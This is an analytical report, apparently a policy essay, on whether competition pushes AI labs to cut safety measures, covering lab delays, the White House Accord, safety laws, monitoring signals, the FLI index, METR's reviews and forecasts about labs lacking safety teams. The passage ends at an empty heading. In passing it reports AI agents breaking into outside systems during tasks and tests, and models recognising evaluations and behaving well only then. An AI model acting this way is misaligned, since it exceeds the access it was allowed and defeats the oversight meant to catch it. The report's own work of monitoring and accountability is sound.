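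The two delays had different causes, however. An incident raises a lab's estimate of the danger, and even the two-lab game predicts that the lab will then take more care. OpenAI's delay shows that it will slow down after an incident, but not that it will slow down to prevent one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

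On the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could protect the company from shareholders who want faster releases. It also required relatively little sacrifice, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

Hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become and wanted labs to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Downes (2026), in a commentary on OpenAI's essay, called this a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That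 is a little harsh, since OpenAI suggested a way to measure progress, based on how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI gave no number for the first limit, so nobody can tell whether it would ever have held back a model. OpenAI's essay also praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so OpenAI does not see the race only as a problem.

Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear to have announced a comparable delay by early December. Both companies joined the White House agreement, and in January Hassabis had supported a pause on the condition that everyone took part. Five days is too short to judge whether they will follow Anthropic's latest measures, but Google released four models in the seven weeks to mid-November, after Amodei first called for pacing.

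| Act | Likely cost to the lab | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back the first Claude for about six months | High | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for four months | High | Z.ai nearly matched its hacking ability by October |
| Anthropic admitted embedded evaluators | Moderate, because outsiders see internal data | Five other companies accepted outside audits, a weaker form of scrutiny |
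| OpenAI delayed training after a security failure | Moderate | Anthropic delayed a training run two months later, for reasons of its own |
| Anthropic postponed pretraining by at least six weeks | Moderate | No similar announcement by early December |
| Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait | Low | No similar announcement by early December |
| OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence | Very low | Anthropic had made its own proposals hours earlier |

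The pause on general releases is harder to classify. Anthropic will lose a lot of money if it has a much better model ready to sell, but little if its next important model was still months from being finished.

### Whether good practices spread

The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for Amodei's "race to the top". Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed three months later, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI now have their own. Governments were also asking for such policies, notably at the Seoul summit, so imitation explains only part of the spread.

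Companies that watch one another closely can also copy the weaknesses in each other's policies. After Anthropic added terms that let it loosen its commitments if rivals were careless, Google DeepMind and OpenAI added similar terms.

Amodei claims that people who join Anthropic tell the companies they turned down about Anthropic's good practices, which is plausible but hard to verify. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that what candidates say may be inaccurate. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice that had little to do with the decision, leaving the other company with a false idea of what applicants want. Researchers could better test the claim by comparing the dates when rivals adopted particular practices with the rivals' records of why candidates turned them down.

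Employees seem to care about the pace of development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter from July, now has 1,386 signatures from people at frontier companies. Signing the letter took little restraint, because it does not ask any employer to slow down. One signatory warned that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse.

The letter also casts some doubt on the race to the top. Its signatories are the people whose choice of employer is supposed to reward careful companies. If competition for staff were strong enough to overcome the pressure to race, they would have less need to ask a government for help. The race to the top seems to work best for practices that barely slow a company down, such as publishing a framework or testing a competitor's model, and there is no clear case in which it made a rival delay a model.

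### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that the others use. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

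- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator; and
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

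The companies also agreed that their models should not hack or enter systems in unintended ways, and that they would meet regularly to set common standards.

The second layer is unusual because it explicitly calls for a team. A lab with no safety staff would be breaking its commitment. But the team's job is to check controls, so a company could satisfy the Accord with a few auditors and nobody researching alignment. xAI would probably have to change the most to comply, since outside reviewers had seen no meaningful safety team there in June. Companies that already had such teams and worked with outside testers would probably have to change the least.

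There is no legal penalty for breaking the promise. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord also sets no limit on speed. Gan's estimate of how much audits could reduce the risk assumed that labs would devote far more of their computing power to safety, which the Accord does not require. An auditor could find that a company's controls work as designed but that the design is inadequate.

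The signatories disagree about what comes next. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei also told reporters it was "a start", but he wants legislation with speed limits. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the agreement as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

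The Accord is therefore stronger evidence that labs will accept checks when their main American rivals face them too than that they will accept a disadvantage alone. It does not cover Chinese developers. Its value will depend on whether the companies publish the auditors' findings, so that each can see whether the others have kept their word.

### Duties that labs cannot lawfully drop

Laws in New York, California, Illinois and the European Union go further than the Accord because companies that break them can face penalties. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, describes the New York and California rules, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the Illinois law.

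| Law | When it applies | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
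| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure |

The California law makes it harder for labs to weaken their safety measures secretly, but they can still do so openly. A lab that skips a test its framework requires is breaking the law, even if every rival has skipped it too. However, the lab may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A competitor clause is also part of the framework, so a lab that relaxes a safeguard under such a clause can still comply with the law.

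The EU rule is stronger in this respect because the duty to assess and reduce severe risks comes from the AI Act, so a company can't remove it by rewriting its own policy. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. But the rule's effect depends on what officials accept as adequate, and a lab could avoid it for a while by using a model only inside the company or releasing it only outside Europe.

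None of these laws requires a company to have an internal safety team, though California protects employees responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a danger. A lab could disband its team, give the required tests to its product engineers or an outside contractor, and still comply. The laws also set no minimum testing time, no minimum share of staff or computing power for safety, and no maximum speed of development. The EU's code of practice asks companies to assign responsibility for severe risks and to give evaluators enough time and resources, but signing it is voluntary. The cuts with the best evidence of competitive pressure, such as shorter testing, therefore remain largely legal.

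The penalties also differ greatly. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and California can fine up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its stock market listing, so a fine of that size would hurt it mainly through embarrassment. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. That is enough to affect whether a lab skips a required test, if it thinks it will be caught.

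### Whether limits protect the leaders

Some opponents suspect that leading labs ask for regulation because it would burden smaller competitors. They can point to Amodei, who wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement among the leading labs to slow down could also resemble a cartel, which is one reason he wants governments involved.

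The state laws try to meet this objection by exempting smaller companies. Amodei points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such thresholds free them from the added burden, and recommends judging the laws by what companies experience. A small developer could still face costs if large customers came to expect the same documents and audits from every supplier.

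The objection is strongest against expensive requirements that apply to everyone, such as licensed testing of every powerful model, because a large company can spread the cost over more sales. It is weaker against the proposed waiting period, a 60-day ban on using a new model for research. The ban would bind only a lab whose model was significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would restrain the leader most and give those behind time to catch up. That may also explain why Anthropic, which is at or near the front, has adopted a wait of only 14 days while its rivals can still use their best models at once.

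## Signs to monitor and how far each can be trusted

The public may not learn that a lab has cut a safety measure until months later, and may never learn why. Outsiders who want earlier warning have to rely on indirect signs. Signs of pressure indicate how much a lab could gain by cutting safety, and signs of response indicate whether it has done so. Observers need both, because a lab may keep its safety measures despite heavy pressure, or drop them for other reasons when pressure is low.

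### Choosing signs that separate two futures

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and AI experts. The organisers described four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced, how many actors led the field, and whether labs and countries cooperated or competed. Experts named and ranked the developments most likely to lead to each world, and the organisers wrote forecasting questions about the top twenty or so.

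This method helps exclude signs that would appear in any future. Suppose 90% of labs would publish a new safety framework in a cooperative future and 80% would in a racing one. A new framework would then be very weak evidence of which future is coming. But if 80% would admit outside evaluators in the cooperative future and only 20% in the racing one, seeing a lab admit them would multiply the estimated odds of cooperation by four.

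One group at the workshop imagined a lasting international pause. In its story, only three companies and the US government could build the strongest models, China was at least five years behind, and a terrorist blackmail campaign run with AI frightened governments into a treaty. Three companies do lead the field in December 2026, but China is much closer than in the story. The break-in by OpenAI's agents was followed by a voluntary accord rather than a treaty.

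The workshop's forecasts are weaker evidence than its method. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative.

### Signs of pressure

| Sign | Source and frequency | Latest public value | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labs near the frontier | Model rankings, at each release | Three: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | A looser definition gives a larger number |
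| Size of the lead | Rankings and executives' estimates, irregularly | Rarely more than a few months between American labs, according to Amodei in November | Leads differ by skill, and public rankings omit unreleased models |
| Release intervals | Company announcements | Four Google models in seven weeks to mid-November | A minor update counts as much as a new generation |
| Funding and stock-market demands | Share prices daily, listed companies' accounts quarterly | Anthropic raised $81 billion from its listing | Money can pay for safety work as well as speed |
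| Gap between internal and public models | Anthropic's risk reports, every three to six months | About a month at Anthropic in mid-July, on one index | A lab may hold a model back out of caution or to use it before rivals can |
| Government statements about rivalry | Speeches and orders, irregularly | Bessent ruled out slowing down because China would not pause | Officials may act more cautiously than they speak |

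The number of labs depends heavily on the definition. The workshop counted any actor whose training run came within a factor of ten of the computing power used for the first transformative AI. Its participants put the chance of more than ten such actors in 2030 at 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policy. A count of companies that have recently ranked first would be far lower.

Release dates can make labs seem to be racing when something else partly explains the timing. xAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public a day later. But OpenAI had first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess it, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had also told Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking ability. These orders are better evidence than Bessent's remark about China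 of how far the government will let labs race.

Critics and executives can also read the same investment differently. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI counted Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power among the signs that the company was racing. Amodei replied that the deals were ordinary business and came before his call for pacing, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Even if he is right about the motive, Anthropic will need a lot of revenue to pay for the computing power, which makes a long delay harder to afford.

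The gap between a lab's internal and public models is the most ambiguous of these signs. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic's August risk report described an internal "Model 2" that was about a month ahead on one index. A lab could have such a gap because it is cautious and still building safeguards, or because it is racing and using the model to speed up its research. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how much capability research the lab does with the unreleased model. The one-month figure was also several weeks old when Anthropic published it.

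### Signs of response

| Sign | Source and frequency | Latest public value | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence, size and authority of safety teams | Company statements, and the Future of Life Institute about twice a year | No meaningful team seen at xAI by June; OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave no headcount | A lab can rename a team, or keep it and ignore its advice |
| Safety's share of computing power | No regular source | No current figure; OpenAI promised one team 20% in 2023 | Much safety work also improves the product |
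| Days of testing before release | Leaks and outside testers' remarks | Under a week for some testers of OpenAI's o3 in 2025 | Automation can fit more tests into fewer days |
| Delay before the system card appears | Company websites, at each release | Six days for Grok 4.5 in July, none for Grok 4.6 in August | A prompt card may contain few real tests, or errors |
| Third-party access | METR's reports, several times a year | METR staff work inside Anthropic | The company may control what evaluators publish |
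| Framework revisions | Company websites, irregularly | Anthropic's version of July 2026 | A longer document can contain weaker promises |
| Incident reports | Company posts, and legal reports in California within 15 days | Four break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests, disclosed by September | A lab that searches harder finds more |
| Whistleblowing | Lawsuits, hearings and resignations | Devin Kim's testimony about xAI in October | Contracts can keep staff silent |

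A safety team's authority matters more than its name. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. They also could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent. The number of releases that safety staff delayed in the past year would be a good measure of this authority.

A rise in reported incidents can be a good sign, because a lab that doesn't search for incidents would have none to report. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff found the missed tests, and a fourth break-in among them, while gathering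 transcripts for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Incident counts from different labs will be comparable only if the labs define incidents the same way and search for them equally hard. The US government may help with the definition. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the government's new AI task force asked Emil Michael, an official, to set up ways of reporting incidents.

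Public resignations are easy to see but hard to interpret. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers left leading labs within about a week in February. Such reports miss people who leave quietly or stay and say nothing. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also asked Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to establish and publicise a whistleblowing policy.

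### Why safety spending is hard to measure

Even a lab that disclosed its spending would have to decide what counts as safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's buyers from those that hurt other people. Training a model to follow instructions mostly protects buyers, who would demand it anyway. If the lab counts this training as safety work, it can raise its reported safety spending by improving the product.

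Suppose a lab uses 100 units of computing power in one year and 300 in the next.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Making the model reliable for customers | 12 units | 54 units |
| Preventing rare disasters | 8 units | 15 units |
| Reported safety share | 20% | 23% |
| Share for preventing rare disasters | 8% | 5% |

The lab could announce that safety's share has grown, and a critic could reply that the share for preventing disasters has shrunk. Both claims would be true, but both would omit that the lab nearly doubled the amount it spends on preventing disasters.

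Whether the smaller share is a problem depends on the kind of safety work. Some safety research has a large fixed cost, so a lab that triples in size doesn't need to triple its spending on it. But labs need to do more testing as they build more models and more capable ones. The amount of testing per major model would therefore be more informative than a single safety percentage for the whole company.

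One useful test is whether the lab would still do the work if customers could not notice the difference. Filters on biological content clearly pass, because they annoy legitimate researchers and lose the lab sales. Interpretability is harder to classify, since the same research can reveal a model's hidden aims or help engineers fix ordinary faults. Labs would also have to publish the same categories every year, or they could change the result by moving staff and chips between them.

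### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index combines many of these signs into a grade. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert graded the areas against fixed standards, chose how much weight to give each indicator, and explained the grades in writing. The institute then averaged the results.

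| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
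| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some of the changes. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by only 0.02 points, so its real decline may have been tiny. xAI's fall is more significant. A D starts at 1.0, so if the boundaries were the same in winter, xAI lost at least 0.35 points. It also dropped from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

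The existential safety grades, which concern the danger of losing control of very advanced AI, are of little use for detecting further decline because six of the nine companies already have an F, the lowest grade. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had also received some of the lowest possible marks in the winter edition.

Outsiders cannot reproduce the scores, because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential and the experts choose their own weights. They also cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement among the experts or an average of a B and a D. The overall grade also combines very different matters. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores do not certify how safely a particular model works in practice.

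Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, writes that Anthropic, the top-graded company, faces questions about whether the US military used its technology in a strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. The reviewers also criticised its military work. A single average grade can hide such problems, because a company can lead on testing and transparency while its customers use its models to do great harm.

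The index is most useful for the evidence behind its grades, such as a missing whistleblowing policy or a weakened pledge, which readers can check and track across editions. The summer edition's evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before the White House Accord and both labs' training delays. The Future of Life Institute still listed that edition among its recent projects in early December.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

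An outside evaluator can examine material that the index's reviewers never see. In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

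They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their agreement therefore offers little reassurance about later models. The main reason for calling the risk low will disappear as the models become more capable, even if Anthropic cuts no safety measures.

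The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. But when a company has a veto, the public sees only the reviews the company allows, and might never learn that one was blocked.

METR has had more access since then. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in mid-October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk assessors, and that it cannot veto what they publish about risk. The company can still remove confidential information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A lab can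 therefore withhold evidence for competitive reasons even when outsiders need it to judge the effects of competition.

METR could at least disclose that there were redactions, and its access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of the August risk report. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2 and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference matters because a doubling is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and METR thought the July models might already have crossed it.

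The summary "METR agrees that the risk is low" can thus leave out METR's doubts about a company's evidence. In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about an earlier model, partly because of its own tests, but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. For instance, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke its access, and that it is too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has published criticisms, so it does not simply approve what Anthropic writes. It also reports that a staff member who spent three weeks attacking some of the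 company's monitoring and security systems found several new weaknesses. But a less friendly evaluator might have found more, and publishing criticisms does not give METR the power to stop a release.

Repeating the same assessment at several labs would make this sign more useful. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. METR argues that regularly assessing a whole company is a much more promising way to judge misalignment risk than testing one model when it goes on sale. Company-wide assessments can cover models that staff already use internally, and they don't depend on the company's release schedule.

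### A lab that halves its testing time

Suppose a lab gives five experts 20 days to test a model. They spend 60 of their 100 combined working days on standard tests and 40 searching for unexpected dangers. The lab then cuts the testing period to 10 days, explaining that it has automated the standard tests. It may have become more efficient, or it may have used automation as an excuse to move two experts to product work and release the model early.

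| | Before | More efficient | Cutting corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing period | 20 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Experts' combined working time | 100 days | 50 days | 30 days |
| Time spent on standard tests | 60 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Time spent searching for unexpected dangers | 40 days | 45 days | 25 days |
| Outside testers' time with the final model | 10 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| Deliberately planted faults found, out of 20 | 15 | 16 | 9 |
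| Testers' requests for more time | 2, both granted | 1, granted | 4, all refused |

The time experts spend searching for surprises distinguishes the two versions of the lab, because the efficient lab has freed its experts for that work. A newspaper that learned only the length of the testing period would treat the two alike. The number of tests would not distinguish them either, since both could run far more automated tests than before.

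The amount of time a lab gives outside testers is another good sign, because automating its own tests gives the lab no reason to give them less. Planted faults measure more directly how well testing works. The lab secretly trains dangerous behaviour into copies of the model and counts how often its testers find it. An outside evaluator should plant the faults, because a lab could choose ones that are easy to find.

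This exercise could also miss a weakness of automation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a standard test may behave well only during that test, so thousands of extra runs would add little. Even the efficient lab, with only ten days of testing, can no longer find dangers like those that took GPT-4's testers two months to discover.

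Of these figures, the public would probably see only the testing period, but evaluators working inside the lab could collect them all and look into why managers set the ten-day limit. If managers chose it to beat a rival's launch date and allowed more time once the lab was further ahead, competition would be the likely cause.

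## The forecast that a leading lab will have no safety team

Whether a lab has a safety team at all is the crudest sign that outsiders can monitor, and forecasters have been estimating the probability that a leading lab will have none since 2024. Metaculus combines its users' estimates of the chances of future events into a community prediction. In June 2026, the prediction that a leading lab would have no internal safety team was 28% for 2030 and 20% for 2036. The same question had already resolved Yes for 2026. Depending on exactly what the question means, these figures can be consistent even though the probability falls with time and the event has already happened once.

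### From a research list to a forecasting question

The question comes from *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, commissioned to improve its models of future AI progress. Gavin Leech, Nuño Sempere, David Mathers and Misha Yagudin compiled it for the consultancy Arb Research. The question is whether there will be "at least one leading lab without an internal safety team" by 2026, 2030, 2034 or 2045. They gave it three stars, their highest rating, and marked it as suitable for a forecasting tournament, but warned that the line between suitable questions and those too hard to resolve was fairly arbitrary.

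The forecast's definition of a leading lab is broad. In the previous two years, the lab must have carried out a training run that used at least a hundredth as much computation as the largest run ever at that time. The largest known run in September 2025 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). A lab training a model then would have needed to use about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to qualify.

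DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 with roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than that. But the largest known run at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵, so the threshold was only 5 × 10²³ and DeepSeek easily passed it. By this definition it was still a leading lab at the start of 2026, although it is not one of the three companies that meet every version of the term.

Will Aldred, a Metaculus analyst, adapted part of the list for the site, according to *Metaculus launches Future of AI series based on research*. Metaculus' *Future of AI* (2024) now contains 69 questions, most based on the list. The safety-team question opened on 12 March 2024 as Metaculus' *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team* (2024). It covers 2026, 2030 and 2036, and its title uses "in the following years" instead of the original list's "by".

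### What forecasters expected

| When Metaculus showed the forecast | 2026 | 2030 | 2036 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 63% | 40% | 29% | – |
| September 2025 | 64% | 37% | 20% | 35 |
| June 2026 | Resolved Yes | 28% | 20% | 41 |

Metaculus showed the September figures beside a related question, Aldred's *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (2024), and the June figures beside its own *AI labs collaborate at least a little on safety in 2030*.

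In September 2025, forecasters still put the probability for 2026 at 64%, although the year was less than four months away. Labs rarely create or disband whole safety teams in so short a time, so much of the uncertainty was probably about the present, such as which companies counted as leading labs, what counted as a team, and what companies had not disclosed about their staff.

The Yes result is weak evidence of how accurate these forecasters are. An event with a 64% chance of happening is only 1.28 times as likely as one with a 50% chance, so someone who had guessed 50% would look almost as good. Judging forecasters' accuracy takes many resolved questions.

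The change in the 2030 forecast is more surprising. A lab with no safety team in 2026 may still have none in 2030, so the Yes result should have raised the 2030 forecast above 37%. Instead, it had dropped to 28% by June. California's law, which took effect in January, may have reassured forecasters. Some may have thought that the Yes result depended on a technicality that would not last. The six additional forecasters may also have been more optimistic than the others.

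### Why the probability can fall with distance

Suppose that a leading lab has no safety team in January 2026, hires one in 2028 and keeps it, while every other lab has one throughout. A point-in-time question, about whether any leading lab lacks a safety team on a particular date, would resolve Yes for 2026 and No for 2030 and 2036. A cumulative question, about whether any leading lab has lacked one at any time by that date, would resolve Yes for all three years.

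The probability that an event will happen by a given date cannot fall as that date moves later, because an event that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2036. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert forecast of 25% that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030.

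Metaculus question titles often make clear whether a forecast is cumulative or for a single point in time. A question about whether a Fields medalist will have spent at least a year trying AI safety research uses the cumulative "before the following years", and its forecasts for 2030 and 2036 are both 90%. A question about open-source frontier models uses the point-in-time "on January 1 of the following years". The safety-team question uses "in the following years", which could mean on 1 January, at some time during the year, or at any time up to then.

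The question most likely concerns the situation on 1 January of each year. It closes on 1 January 2036, which would make little sense if it covered the whole of that year. If it were cumulative, the Yes for 2026 would also have resolved the 2030 and 2036 parts, but Metaculus left both open and forecasters gave them low probabilities. This is an inference from the dates and forecasts, not from the resolution criteria, and some forecasters may have read the title differently.

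### Which lab settled 2026

It is unclear which lab led to the Yes for 2026. It may have been xAI, where outside reviewers saw no meaningful safety team by June, but the timing makes this uncertain. If the question concerned 1 January, Jimmy Ba's departure as xAI's head of safety, which Fortune reported in February, came too late to affect the answer. xAI had also adopted a safety framework two days before that date.

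DeepSeek might also fit the forecast. In early December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company had apparently done no safety testing before releasing its v3.2 model. That is evidence of poor safety practice shortly before the relevant date, but a company with a safety team can still release a model without testing it. DeepSeek also reportedly tests for some dangerous capabilities.

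The failing grades that the Future of Life Institute gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral do not establish that any of them lacks a safety team either, because the grades cover much more than that. Mistral might count as a leading lab under the hundredfold rule but not under a stricter one.

The later forecasts depend on which lab settled the question. If it was xAI, its new safety documents and its promise under the White House Accord to have an internal team check its controls would be reasons to expect a No in 2030. If it was DeepSeek, neither would be relevant.

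### What the forecasts imply year by year

A Yes in 2026 could be followed by forecasts of 28% for 2030 and 20% for 2036 if two yearly chances stay constant. When at least one leading lab has no safety team, the chance that all of them will have one a year later would have to be about 35%. When all of them have one, the chance that at least one will have none a year later would have to be about 8.5%.

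The probability for each year follows from the year before:

next year's probability = 0.65 × this year's + 0.085 × (1 − this year's)

Starting from 100% in 2026, this gives 65% in 2027. For 2028 it gives 0.65 × 65% plus 0.085 × 35%, or about 45%.

| January | Chance that a leading lab has no safety team |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 100% |
| 2027 | 65% |
| 2028 | 45% |
| 2029 | 34% |
| 2030 | 28% |
| 2031 | 24% |
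| 2033 | 21% |
| 2036 | 20% |

The probability levels off at 0.085 ÷ (0.085 + 0.35), or about 20%, where moves in the two directions balance. It has almost reached this level by 2036, so what happened in 2026 hardly affects the forecast for that year.

At these rates, there is about an 18% chance that every January from 2026 to 2030, at least one leading lab has no safety team. The other 10 percentage points of the 2030 forecast come from cases in which every lab has a team at some point and one later does not. The chance that the first situation continues through 2036 is only about 1%, so almost all of the 2036 forecast comes from the second kind of case.

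The chance that a leading lab has no safety team in January 2036 is 20%, but at these rates there is a 58% chance that this is true in at least one January from 2030 to 2036. The 58% figure matters more to someone worried about a dangerous model coming from such a lab.

However, the 58% depends heavily on the assumption of constant rates. The forecasts would be almost the same if there were a 20% chance that some leading lab never builds a safety team and an 80% chance that the gap eventually closes for good, in which case it has a 44% chance of closing each year until it does. No new cases would then arise, and the chance of a Yes in at least one January from 2030 to 2036 would be only 28%. Two forecasts are too few to show which description is closer to what forecasters believe.

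The rates are also sensitive to small changes in the forecasts. If the 2036 forecast were 15% instead of 20%, the yearly chance of a new case would fall from 8.5% to about 5%. The rates would vary over time, because a new law or a serious accident could change several labs' behaviour at once. If the Yes for 2026 depended on a disputed definition, part of the expected fall may reflect doubt about how Metaculus will judge the later dates rather than an expectation that labs will hire safety staff.

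### What could justify the fall

Laws give labs a growing reason to employ safety staff, though no law requires a safety team. A company that hired contractors for the required tests and reports would probably still want employees who understood the work. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts think governments are about as likely as not to start restricting releases by 2030. If that happens, a lab that cannot answer a regulator's questions could lose months of sales.

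The number of leading labs may also fall. The more labs there are, the more likely it is that at least one has no safety team, even if each is very likely to have one. The table shows this chance for different numbers of labs, assuming for simplicity that each lab decides independently.

| Number of leading labs | Each has a 2% chance of having no team | Each has a 5% chance | Each has a 10% chance |
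|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 14% | 27% |
| 6 | 11% | 26% | 47% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 65% |

A forecast of about 28% is therefore consistent with three labs that each have a 10% chance of having no safety team, or six that each have a 5% chance. With four labs at 5% instead of six, the chance that at least one has no team would fall from 26% to 19%, a drop nearly as large as the difference between the forecasts for 2030 and 2036. The number of labs could fall as the largest training runs become more expensive, because some companies may no longer be able to use even a hundredth as much computation as the leader.

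Forecasters may also expect labs to take the danger more seriously as models become more capable. Events like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which came after the June forecast, could persuade hesitant executives to hire safety staff. But the answer depends on the least cautious leading lab, whose managers are likely to be the hardest to persuade. Growing concern could therefore lead most labs to expand their safety teams without changing the answer.

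### What could undermine it

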